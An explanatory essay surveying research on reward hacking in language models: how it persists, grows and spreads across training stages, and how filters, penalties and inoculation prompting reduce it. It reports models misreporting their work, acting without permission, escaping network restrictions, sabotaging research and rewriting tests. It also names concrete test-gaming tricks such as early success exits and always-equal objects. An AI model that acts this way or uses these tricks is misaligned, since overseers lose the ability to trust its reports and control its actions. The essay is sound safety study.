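In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex that October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it did so because internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI found the problem late, after it had built the model but before the public could use it.

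The model also went beyond what users had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise red flags*, it could continue a task without asking for permission and use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness", as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits.

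The tests showed failures, but OpenAI still had to investigate their cause. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks more strongly than it penalised overstepping, which would explain why persistence and unauthorised actions increased together. That would be close to reward hacking, but OpenAI had not established that this was the cause. Without a known cause, the stage at which the defect was introduced is also unknown, so there is no way to calculate the delay before it was found or a cost-to-fix ratio.

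The reported loss was the October release. OpenAI kept the underlying model and continued to refine it, and according to Digital Trends, the work could help shape later versions of GPT-6. So there is no sign that the company threw away the whole pipeline, which would have been the largest repair in the 125-unit example. The news reports don't give the amount of computing used for the repair or identify which stages, if any, OpenAI repeated.

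OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The gap doesn't measure repair time, because Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had also paused training on its most capable systems for a while, and it doesn't report whether the new model was built from the shelved one.

Part of the problem may have remained in GPT-6.2 Astra. The system card that thezvi quotes describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the shelved model's inaccurate reporting. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra reported more or less accurately than GPT-6.1 Astra.

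OpenAI caught a different problem much sooner, while the model was still in training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent, a model that acts through software tools, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The response was disruptive despite the early discovery, because OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

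## Whether reward hacking grows from one training stage to the next

The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't describe the model's behaviour after each stage, so we can't tell from them whether its problems grew during training. Researchers have tracked reward hacking across stages in much smaller models. Their results are relevant to whether reward hacking "compounds", which could mean four things here.

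Suppose a coding model rewrites tests on 2 percent of its tasks after supervised fine-tuning. The habit persists if the model still does this after reinforcement learning. It becomes more frequent if the rate rises, say to 40 percent. It spreads if the model starts to cheat on tasks that the training didn't cover, such as filling in a spreadsheet. It becomes harder to remove if removing it takes more training steps after reinforcement learning than it would have after fine-tuning, say 500 instead of 50.

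Only the difficulty of removing reward hacking shows how much work a repair takes, and measuring it requires experiments on models that already cheat often. The persistence, frequency and spread of reward hacking still matter, because they determine whether anything is left to repair and how much harm the model does in the meantime.

### A simplified model of growth

Simple arithmetic shows how reinforcement learning could turn a rare habit into a common one. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of any real training run. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the model cheats. The odds of cheating are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so a share of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. Assume that each update of the weights multiplies the odds by the same factor, exp(*a*). Then

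odds after *t* updates = starting odds × exp(*a* × *t*)

With *a* = 0.1, each update raises the odds by about 10.5 percent. A model that starts out cheating on 1 percent of its attempts reaches 50 percent after about 46 updates. One that starts at 0.01 percent needs about 92, so a starting rate a hundred times lower only doubles the number of updates.

Growth then levels off because the share can't exceed 100 percent. Depending on the starting point, ten updates raise the share from 1 to 2.7 percent, from 50 to 73 percent, or from 90 to 96 percent, so proportional growth is fastest when reward hacking is rare.

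The value of *a* depends on how well the model does without cheating. A successful cheat scores the same as an honest solution, so cheating has an advantage only because honest attempts sometimes fail. Suppose *a* is proportional to the share of honest attempts that fail, and equals 0.1 when half of them do. If only a tenth fail, *a* drops to 0.02, and cheating takes about 230 updates to climb from 1 to 50 percent, instead of 46. If none fail, cheating has no advantage and doesn't grow.

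The calculation also assumes that every update can reward cheating. But GRPO can't reward a cheat that the model hasn't tried. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts is a cheat is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 256 attempts per update and a cheating rate of 1 percent, about 92 percent of updates include a cheat. At 0.01 percent, about 2.5 percent do, so training takes around 40 updates on average before the first cheat appears. The figure of 92 updates is therefore too low for such a rare habit. If the rate is one in a billion, a run of 600 updates has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of including any cheat.

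EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that developers could use this kind of reasoning to judge a training run before starting it, if they could measure such tiny rates. It adds that measuring them is hard because so many different pieces of text would count as a hack.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) fitted a similar growth model to real training runs, mainly to predict when hacking would take over. Like the illustration, their model tracks the logarithm of the odds, but it does so separately for each training problem and lets cheating on one problem affect the others. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, using two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights.

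Some of Deng and colleagues' results fit the illustration. Allowing the model more attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, presumably because the model found the exploit sooner. Hacking also took over earlier when training went from easy problems to hard ones than it did under many other orderings. They suggest this happened because the hard problems came last, when there were few correct solutions to compete with the cheats.

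But the starting rate alone was a poor guide. Some models that cheated more at the start took much longer to reach 50 percent than models that had hardly cheated. Repeated runs with identical settings also reached that point at different times. A single constant *a* therefore can't describe real training.

### What 190 bad examples did

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether an earlier stage can start this growth. They first used reinforcement learning alone on eight Qwen and Meta Llama models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights, rewarding them for passing the test and formatting the answer correctly. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat without any contaminated fine-tuning. The other six got better at the puzzles.

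They then took the six models that hadn't learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on o4-mini's 15,599 examples, about 190 of which (1.2 percent) were cheats. After that, they repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking rose sharply only in this last stage, when Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached rates of 80 to 90 percent. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3 percent of the puzzles when it always chose the most likely next piece of text, and on 85 percent when it chose more randomly.

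Both models also solved fewer puzzles as they cheated more, so cheating replaced correct solutions as well as failures. Based on the illustration, we would expect this from a trick that works on every puzzle.

The other models were more resistant. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated on less than 20 percent of the puzzles, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout.

Khalifa and colleagues showed that the 190 cheats in the fine-tuning examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to cheat. When they removed the cheats from the examples and then ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model ended up solving about 78 percent of the puzzles.

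This is good evidence for part of premise 2. In Qwen2.5-7B, the tendency entered during fine-tuning, hardly showed there, survived into the next stage and became far more frequent. The illustration suggests how so few examples could matter. If they raised the starting rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, they would eliminate about 69 updates of growth and most of the wait for the first cheat.

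### The share of cheats in the examples

A second experiment varied the contamination. Khalifa and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats, and used them on three models with about 3 billion weights. In all three, hacking took off latest with the 5 percent set. For Llama-3.2-3B the share affected only the timing, since every version ended at a rate of about 80 percent. The two Qwen models levelled off at different heights:

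| Model | 5 percent cheats | 10 or 20 percent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19 percent hacking | about 45–52 percent hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40 percent hacking | about 45–52 percent hacking |

The paper attributes the effect to the share of cheats, since the sets were all the same size. But with the size fixed, doubling the share also doubled the number of cheats, from 100 to 200 and then 400, so this experiment can't separate the two. Comparing it with the first experiment helps a little. There, Llama-3.2-3B trained on about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples and ended below 20 percent. Here, it reached about 80 percent with only 100 cheats among 2,000 examples. This suggests that the share matters more than the number, although the larger set also contained many more honest examples.

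An earlier stage may also reduce later hacking. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60 percent of the puzzles after reinforcement learning alone, but on about 19 percent when it was first fine-tuned on examples that included 5 percent cheats. The 1,900 honest examples may have reduced cheating more than the 100 cheats increased it, perhaps by making the model better at the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues didn't set out to test this, and a direct test would need a model fine-tuned on 2,000 honest examples for comparison.

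### Text from before fine-tuning

A tendency to reward hack could also start earlier, in the documents a model trains on before it learns to follow instructions. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on synthetic documents with facts about how coding tests run. A submission could cheat on those tests in three known ways: ending the program early with a signal that reports success, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, or adding a settings file that turns failures into passes. The models then went through clean instruction tuning, followed by 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. The reinforcement learning prompts didn't mention hacking.

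All four models learned to hack during the last stage, and whatever they had learned from the documents had persisted through an entire clean stage. The researchers counted code as a hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the flawed test and failed a stricter one, so ordinary bugs don't explain the result.

However, the documents gave the models knowledge of how to cheat, not necessarily a tendency to do it. If the models had no inclination to cheat until reinforcement learning rewarded it, then the defect entered in the last stage, and the documents only made the cheats easier to find. In a later experiment by Hu and colleagues, models that had been through both stages led other models to cheat, while models that had skipped either one had almost no such effect. This is a hint that both stages mattered, but it is only indirect evidence about the models' own habits, because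 the experiment measured their influence on other models.

One of the four was Llama-3.1-8B, the model that stayed near zero in Countdown-Code. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) likewise reports hack rates of 45 to 50 percent for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and OLMo models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and 8 percent for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion. Llama's near-zero rate in the number puzzles is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Very small models may cheat less because they don't find the exploit, in which case their low rates are no reason to expect a large model to cheat as little.

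At a much larger scale, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks. This supports the idea that the training stage matters, but it can't show whether reinforcement learning created the behavior or amplified a tendency from earlier training.

Early text can also improve a model's behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measured how often models chose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions at the end of training. Adding text in which AI systems behave well led to low rates, and the effect survived later training. But the rates were low regardless of when the researchers added the text, so on this measure a later intervention worked as well as an early one. The questions don't involve gaming a score, so the result may not carry over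 to reward hacking.

### From teacher to student

The Qwen models picked up o4-mini's cheats from examples that showed them openly and that a careful check could have removed. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a tendency can also pass from a teacher model to a student through data with no visible connection to it. They made a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion weights cheat at chess by adding a fixed signal to its internal calculations. Its opponent was a chess engine that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They then had this teacher write 100,000 sequences of numbers and trained copies of the original model on them.

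The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of their chess games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students of teachers without this signal cheated in at most 7.3 percent of games, so training on numbers alone didn't cause the increase. Each student played only 64 games per evaluation, but all three tried to cheat in at least half of them.

If this happened in ordinary training, a developer could remove every visible cheat from the examples and still pass on the habit. But there are reasons to doubt that it would happen often. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which contain more information than the text alone. They were also copies of the same model as the teacher. In a separate experiment on counting letters, the skill did not transfer to a different company's model. That may be why filtering worked for Khalifa and colleagues,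 whose teacher and students came from different companies. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and don't claim that such transfer matters in commercial training.

The student also cheated less than its teacher, which tried to cheat in nearly every game. This is evidence that the habit persists, but not that it grows. If the same proportion were lost each time, the habit would fade over several generations of models, unless each generation also went through reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating.

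Other unwanted behaviour can grow when a model is repeatedly trained on its own responses. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with models that refused 20 harmful requests. They gave each model a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", and trained it to respond the same way without the cue. They then used the updated model to generate the responses for the next round of training. By the end, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests had risen from 31 to 97 percent in one model and from 26 to 94 percent in another.

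There was no score to game, so this wasn't reward hacking. Each round was also only a small update, so the rounds don't correspond to successive models that a company might release. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used randomly generated harmless requests in early trials, the models didn't get worse. Repeated training on a model's own output can amplify a bad habit, but whether it does depends on the material.

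Whether a rare bad habit grows in the next training stage also depends heavily on how that stage scores it. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher model scores a student model's own attempts. In one setting, the teacher gave high scores to a few bad responses that were rare at the start, and training made them common until the student's performance collapsed. A student that started with a cleaner mix of responses avoided this. In another setting, the teacher gave better scores to better responses.

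### Spread to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues checked whether reward hacking spread to new problems by testing three of their models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems not used in the training. Each problem had up to three visible tests, and the rest were hidden. A monitoring model, gpt-5-nano, checked whether solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for example by returning memorised answers.

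Before this training, the monitor flagged 4 percent of such solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 3 percent from Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number puzzles, it flagged 41 and 38 percent, respectively. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning, so most of its increase came in the later stage. On harder problems from the website LeetCode, the three models ended at 10 to 14 percent.

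In the number puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to cheat by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval the models mostly wrote the expected answers into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the score. That is plausible, but the two tasks were fairly similar. Both prompts presented a solution file and a test file in the same format and told the model that it would be rewarded only if the test passed. The evidence would be stronger if the cheating also spread to tasks that look quite different.

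The percentages may also exaggerate the increase because they cover only solutions that pass the visible tests. If a model passes on 60 of 100 problems and cheats on 3 of those, its rate is 5 percent. If later training makes it worse at programming and it passes on only 30, still with 3 cheats, the rate doubles to 10 percent although the model cheats no more often. It would take a large loss of skill to turn 3 percent into 38 this way, but the effect could account for part of the change. The monitor's judgements also agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

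EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports less spread of reward hacking. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found the behavior harder than expected to produce with reinforcement learning. Qwen models learned it very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that in Qwen 3 models, reward hacking learned on one coding problem tends not to spread to others. It spread much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments.

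Some experiments found that reward hacking spread well beyond coding. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to game the score on coding tasks and found that its sycophancy, or habit of agreeing with users to please them, rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training on sycophancy also raised cheating on code, from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

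Learning to reward hack can also lead to worse behaviour. thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, quotes a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the study, a model was given hints about how to hack and then trained on some of the company's real coding tasks. When it learned to hack, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, ran similar experiments at the UK AI Security Institute without a company's training tasks. The most serious misbehaviour appeared in models that learned about the exploits from a prompt, but the overall rate of misbehaviour was higher in some of the models that learned about them from documents.

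If this kind of spread is common, it supports premise 3 and so strengthens the case for acting early, because sabotage adds to the harm that late discovery allows.

### Cheating that spreads without training

Reward hacking can also increase while a model's weights stay the same. Hu and colleagues gave models code written by a model that had learned to hack, presented it as a teammate's work, and asked them to solve new problems. With three examples from one such teammate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 52 percent of its submissions, and with ten, in about 85 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and most of the open models stayed below 1 percent.

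They then let each model pass its work on to the next and derived a condition for hacking to grow along such a chain. Let *k* be the number of examples each model sees, *θ* the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* the chance that it succeeds without having seen any. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share by about

*R* = *k* × *θ* ÷ *u*

Suppose *k* is 5 and *θ* is 0.1. *R* is about 0.6 on easy tasks, where *u* is 0.8, and cheating dies out. On hard tasks, where *u* is 0.2, *R* is 2.5 and cheating spreads. As in the illustration of training, cheating grows faster where honest success is rare.

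Memory can have a similar effect on a single model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row. The models kept a memory from game to game and had a hidden way to find the answer. They often needed several games to discover this shortcut, but after cheating once, they almost always cheated again.

A developer could stop this kind of growth without retraining the model, by clearing the memory or removing the bad examples. It becomes a training problem if someone uses the resulting work as example answers for the next model.

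### Filters, penalties and warnings

Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways to keep Qwen2.5-7B from learning to hack. One was the filter that removed the cheats before fine-tuning. The others left the contaminated examples in place and acted during reinforcement learning. All of them kept hacking below 20 percent, but they had very different effects on how well the model solved the puzzles:

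| Intervention | What happened to correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Remove the cheats before fine-tuning | Rose to about 78 percent, the best result |
| Lower the score for cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Tell the model not to change the test | Settled near 40 percent |
| Give a stricter version of that warning | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |

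A low rate of hacking isn't enough to call an intervention a success, because a model that never cheats is still useless if it solves nothing.

The penalties were mild enough that a cheat still scored more than an honest failure. An honest solution earned 1 point, and a cheat earned 1 point minus a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. With a penalty of 0.5, GRPO discourages a cheat only if the average score for that puzzle is above 0.5. On a puzzle where two attempts cheat and six fail honestly, the average is 0.125, so training still favours the cheats. The penalties must therefore have worked mainly through puzzles that the model could often solve. Larger penalties worked better and also reduced the spread of cheating to other tasks. As the penalty increased, the cheating rate fell from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on the LeetCode problems.

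The filter worked best, which favours acting before the model learns the tendency. But a penalty one stage later also worked, so the problem could still be controlled after fine-tuning on the bad examples. Neither result shows how hard a late repair would be. The model still hardly cheated when reinforcement learning began, so the penalties applied during that stage only had to keep cheating from increasing.

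### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is the opposite of a warning. During training, the developer tells the model that the exploit is allowed, then omits this instruction when people use the model. Khalifa and colleagues added a note saying that the environment had a loophole and that the model could make the test always return "True". Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated almost every time with the note and hardly at all without it.

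A likely explanation is that training changes only what it needs to. If a model normally cheats on 1 percent of tasks, training that rewards cheating has to change its normal behaviour a great deal. If the instruction alone gets it to cheat on 90 percent, training has much less to change, and the model can learn to cheat when given permission. The instruction therefore has to bring out the cheating before training begins. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier research in which instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly also protected better against it. Many of the instructions tested in the paper failed to bring it out, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

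The tendency can remain in the weights after inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied the method to models trained on insecure code, a kind of training that can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. The inoculated models rarely did so by default, but an instruction such as "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back. Even the harmless-looking "You write secure code" brought back some of it. Inoculation is therefore closer to containing a defect than to preventing it.

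Inoculation can still limit the spread to other behaviour. According to thezvi's account of the Anthropic study, presenting reward hacking as acceptable during training stopped the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection earlier by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents didn't protect the model from wider misbehaviour after it learned to hack. The models and set-ups differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of early and late action, but in these two studies the permission worked only when it came with the task.

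## How hard learned reward hacking is to remove

Khalifa and colleagues tested their remedies on a model that had hardly cheated yet. To assess premise 2, we also need to know whether reward hacking takes more work to remove from a model that has been doing it for longer.

### The same correction after different delays

Researchers could test whether reward hacking becomes harder to remove the longer training continues. They would train a model until it began to cheat, keep training it, and save checkpoints 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps later. Then they would apply the same correction to each checkpoint and count the steps and examples needed to bring cheating back to its original rate. They would also measure how much ability each checkpoint lost, and whether the cheating returned once ordinary training resumed. If every correction took 50 steps, delay would not have made the cheating harder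 to remove. If the corrections took 50, 60, 120 and 240 steps, the results would meet the test for a delayed issue effect.

No published study appears to have done all of this for reward hacking, though two have varied the delay in related experiments.

Late repairs could take longer because the model cheats more often by then. Suppose each correction step divides the odds of cheating by 1.105, the same factor by which each update multiplied them in the illustration of growth. Reducing the rate from 10 to 1 percent takes 24 steps, while reducing it from 90 to 1 percent takes 68. The late repair takes almost three times as long, although each step is equally effective. The increase levels off, since starting from 99 percent takes 92 steps.

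Reinforcement learning may also become less effective once a model cheats almost every time. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight of its attempts cheat and get the same low score. If the attempts are independent and the cheating rate is the same on every problem, all eight cheat on 0.4 percent of problems when the model cheats half the time, on 43 percent when it cheats 90 percent of the time, and on 92 percent when it cheats 99 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because the developer supplies the honest answers.

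### Two experiments that varied the timing

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) came closest to the experiment described above. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Because the reward depended mainly on correct answers, the model learned to rely on clues other than the order of events in the video. Xu measured this by shuffling the frames of each video and counting how often the answer stayed the same. The share of unchanged answers was 0.75 to 0.78 for about the first 16 training steps, rose sharply by step 24 and levelled off around 0.91.

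Xu then took checkpoints from before, during and after this rise and trained each for 50 more steps, penalizing correct answers that didn't change when the frames were shuffled.

| When the penalty began | Share of unchanged answers at that point | Share with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | about 0.75–0.78 | 0.60 at the end |
| During the rise | between the other two | about 0.74–0.78 at the end |
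| After the rise | about 0.91 | about 0.78–0.88 throughout |

This is the best evidence that the same correction achieves less when applied later. But the evidence comes from one model with a single run for each starting point, and the runs began at different levels. Every correction also stopped after 50 steps, so we don't know how many steps a full repair would have taken. If a full repair means returning to the early level of 0.75 to 0.78, the penalty that began during the rise achieved it.

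Another of Xu's runs makes the benefit of acting early less certain. The shortcut formed even though this run used the same penalty from the first step. The share of unchanged answers peaked at about 0.89, then fell to 0.67 within 150 steps, so a longer correction might have worked on the late checkpoint too.

The penalty may also have damaged the model. For answers in the right format, a correct one earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0.1. The penalty took a full point from correct answers that didn't depend on the order of the frames, so they earned 0, less than a wrong answer. If a question can be answered from a single frame, this teaches the model to get it wrong. Accuracy was 0.82 without the penalty and 0.61 with it. Xu interprets the drop mainly as the loss of correct answers that the model had reached without watching the video, but some of it could be lost ability. These figures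 compare penalty sizes, not starting times, so they don't show whether a later correction does more damage.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that delaying the repair did not make it take longer. They fine-tuned three models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, on misaligned answers for different numbers of steps and then switched to benign answers. Misbehaviour fell to its starting level within a few steps, however long the bad training had lasted. They repeated the runs with three random seeds, but measured misbehaviour on only 44 prompts.

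Huang and colleagues took repaired checkpoints whose rate of misbehaviour was within 3 percentage points of the original and trained them on the misaligned answers again. The models that had trained longer on those answers the first time relapsed sooner, though a test given right after the repair would have shown no difference between them. Delaying the repair therefore made it less durable, which would matter to a developer who planned further training on data that might contain the same fault.

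Huang and colleagues' explanation is that training on a narrow set of answers creates a "rebound force" that pulls the model back. The force grows as one kind of answer dominates and as those answers become more alike. In a separate experiment, models that had learned safe behaviour from near-identical answers lost it faster than models that had learned from varied ones, even when both started from the same safety rate. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned only one way to cheat might be easier to correct than one that has learned many, though they didn't test this.

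The two experiments may disagree partly because their training methods differed. Huang and colleagues gave their models good answers to imitate, whereas Xu's model had to produce better answers itself before training could reward them. But the models and the unwanted habits also differed. Neither experiment involved a coding model that tampers with tests, and Huang and colleagues' experiment had no score to game.

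*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also varies timing, but it studies prevention. It adds safety data at different points in pretraining, so it doesn't measure how hard an established habit is to remove.

### Safety training at Anthropic

The most realistic evidence about late correction comes from an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which a model that learned to hack also began to sabotage research. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic researchers' attempt to correct such models. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, on prompts resembling ordinary chat.

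After safety training, misbehaviour disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 percent of it remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks with tools. A model that sabotaged 20 percent of its agentic tasks before the training could therefore still sabotage 14 percent afterwards, and a developer who tested only its chat answers would think the problem was gone.

Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, which would leave 2 to 5 percent in the same example. This favours acting while the model learns to hack over correcting it afterwards, but the comparison isn't exact because the 70 percent comes from the tests where the late correction did worst.

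How the researchers used the permission also mattered more than when they gave it. In another version, they took finished attempts, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was acceptable, and fine-tuned a model on the result. The model still misbehaved, especially in agentic tests. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works better when a model learns from attempts it made itself with the permission already in the prompt.

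These results don't show that repair gets harder with delay, because *Conditional misalignment* doesn't report a comparison of early and late safety training. Training on chat prompts might have left the same gap even if it had begun as soon as the hacking appeared, because it didn't cover agentic tasks. To find out how much work a late repair requires, researchers would need to include agentic tasks in the safety training and vary when it starts.

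The 70 percent figure also refers to the broader misbehaviour that followed reward hacking, not the hacking itself. The two can change separately, since the inoculated models kept hacking but misbehaved less in other ways. The study therefore mainly supports premise 3, because a model can still do harm after an incomplete late correction.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

In experiments, some models have recovered from emergent misalignment after very little training. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start to give dangerous medical advice.

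*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a repair of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further fine-tuning on secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent in 35 steps. By the paper's count, this took 120 examples, or 2 percent of the number that had caused the misalignment. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps.

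The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, though it had mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. The paper warns that light fine-tuning may not reverse other kinds of misalignment.

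A quick recovery can also depend on irrelevant features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair it, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the protection against relapse clearly disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They say in the abstract that rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but in their results they still describe a recovery soon afterwards.

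Going back to an earlier checkpoint may be another low-effort option. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in fine-tuning, after the models had nearly mastered the intended task. Stopping earlier or going back a short way could often avoid it without losing much. In a second set of experiments with medical data, stopping early avoided a related problem, a broader loss of truthfulness, in 67 percent of cases.

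Reward hacking could be harder to reverse than emergent misalignment. When GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, its training didn't reward it for giving dangerous medical advice, so it could stop without losing any reward. A model that rewrites tests has been rewarded for doing so. If the developer corrects it and then resumes reinforcement learning with the same faulty grader, the model can learn to rewrite tests again. A fair evaluation of the correction would therefore continue with ordinary training afterwards, which these brief reversals didn't do.

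### Half an hour of training for each failure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested repairs for a wider range of problems. The ten failures included deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs and reward hacking. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on an open model. The models had about 2 to 7 billion weights, and each method was limited to roughly 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

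They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.60 to 0.70 would have closed 25 percent of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five tests, which drops to zero if even one test shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on only one test.

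The top-ranked method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The repaired models did better in nearly all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI invented new situations and questioned the model for up to five turns. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce many known failures in finished models without repeating their training, but the reduction can be partial. When Chen and colleagues tested parts of their system on models' tendency to agree with users, the full version closed only 23 percent of the gap in one comparison and 29 percent in another.

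The repairs may also have made the models less capable. After the best repair for reward hacking, the model scored 10 points lower on school mathematics. Scores for following instructions fell after each of the ten repairs. Chen and colleagues accepted these results because their check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. They say the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability was unchanged.

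Half an hour of training is also only part of the cost, because the agents first had to find a method that worked. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Access to Claude cost about $4 an hour per agent, or up to about $960 per failure, and the graphics processors cost extra. A company could easily afford this for a small model, but each trial would cost more on a large one.

Chen and colleagues also tried correcting a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create the training data, and after about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced a set of roughly 2,400 examples. The corrected version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The correction came fairly early, before the model had been through most of Anthropic's alignment training.

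None of these experiments compares early and late repairs of the same failure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their results show that a late repair can take little effort, but an earlier one might have taken even less.

### Removal or suppression

If a model rarely misbehaves after a correction, training may have removed the tendency or only suppressed it in situations like those tested. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 number puzzles until it stops rewriting the test file. The model may have learned not to tamper with tests at all, or only not to do so in number puzzles. Testing it on more number puzzles wouldn't show which it had learned.

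Dubiński and colleagues looked for this difference in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. They asked each of three corrected models eight questions unrelated to code, 100 times per question. With ordinary prompts, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the insecure-code examples, the rate rose to 0.41 percent, about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this setting.

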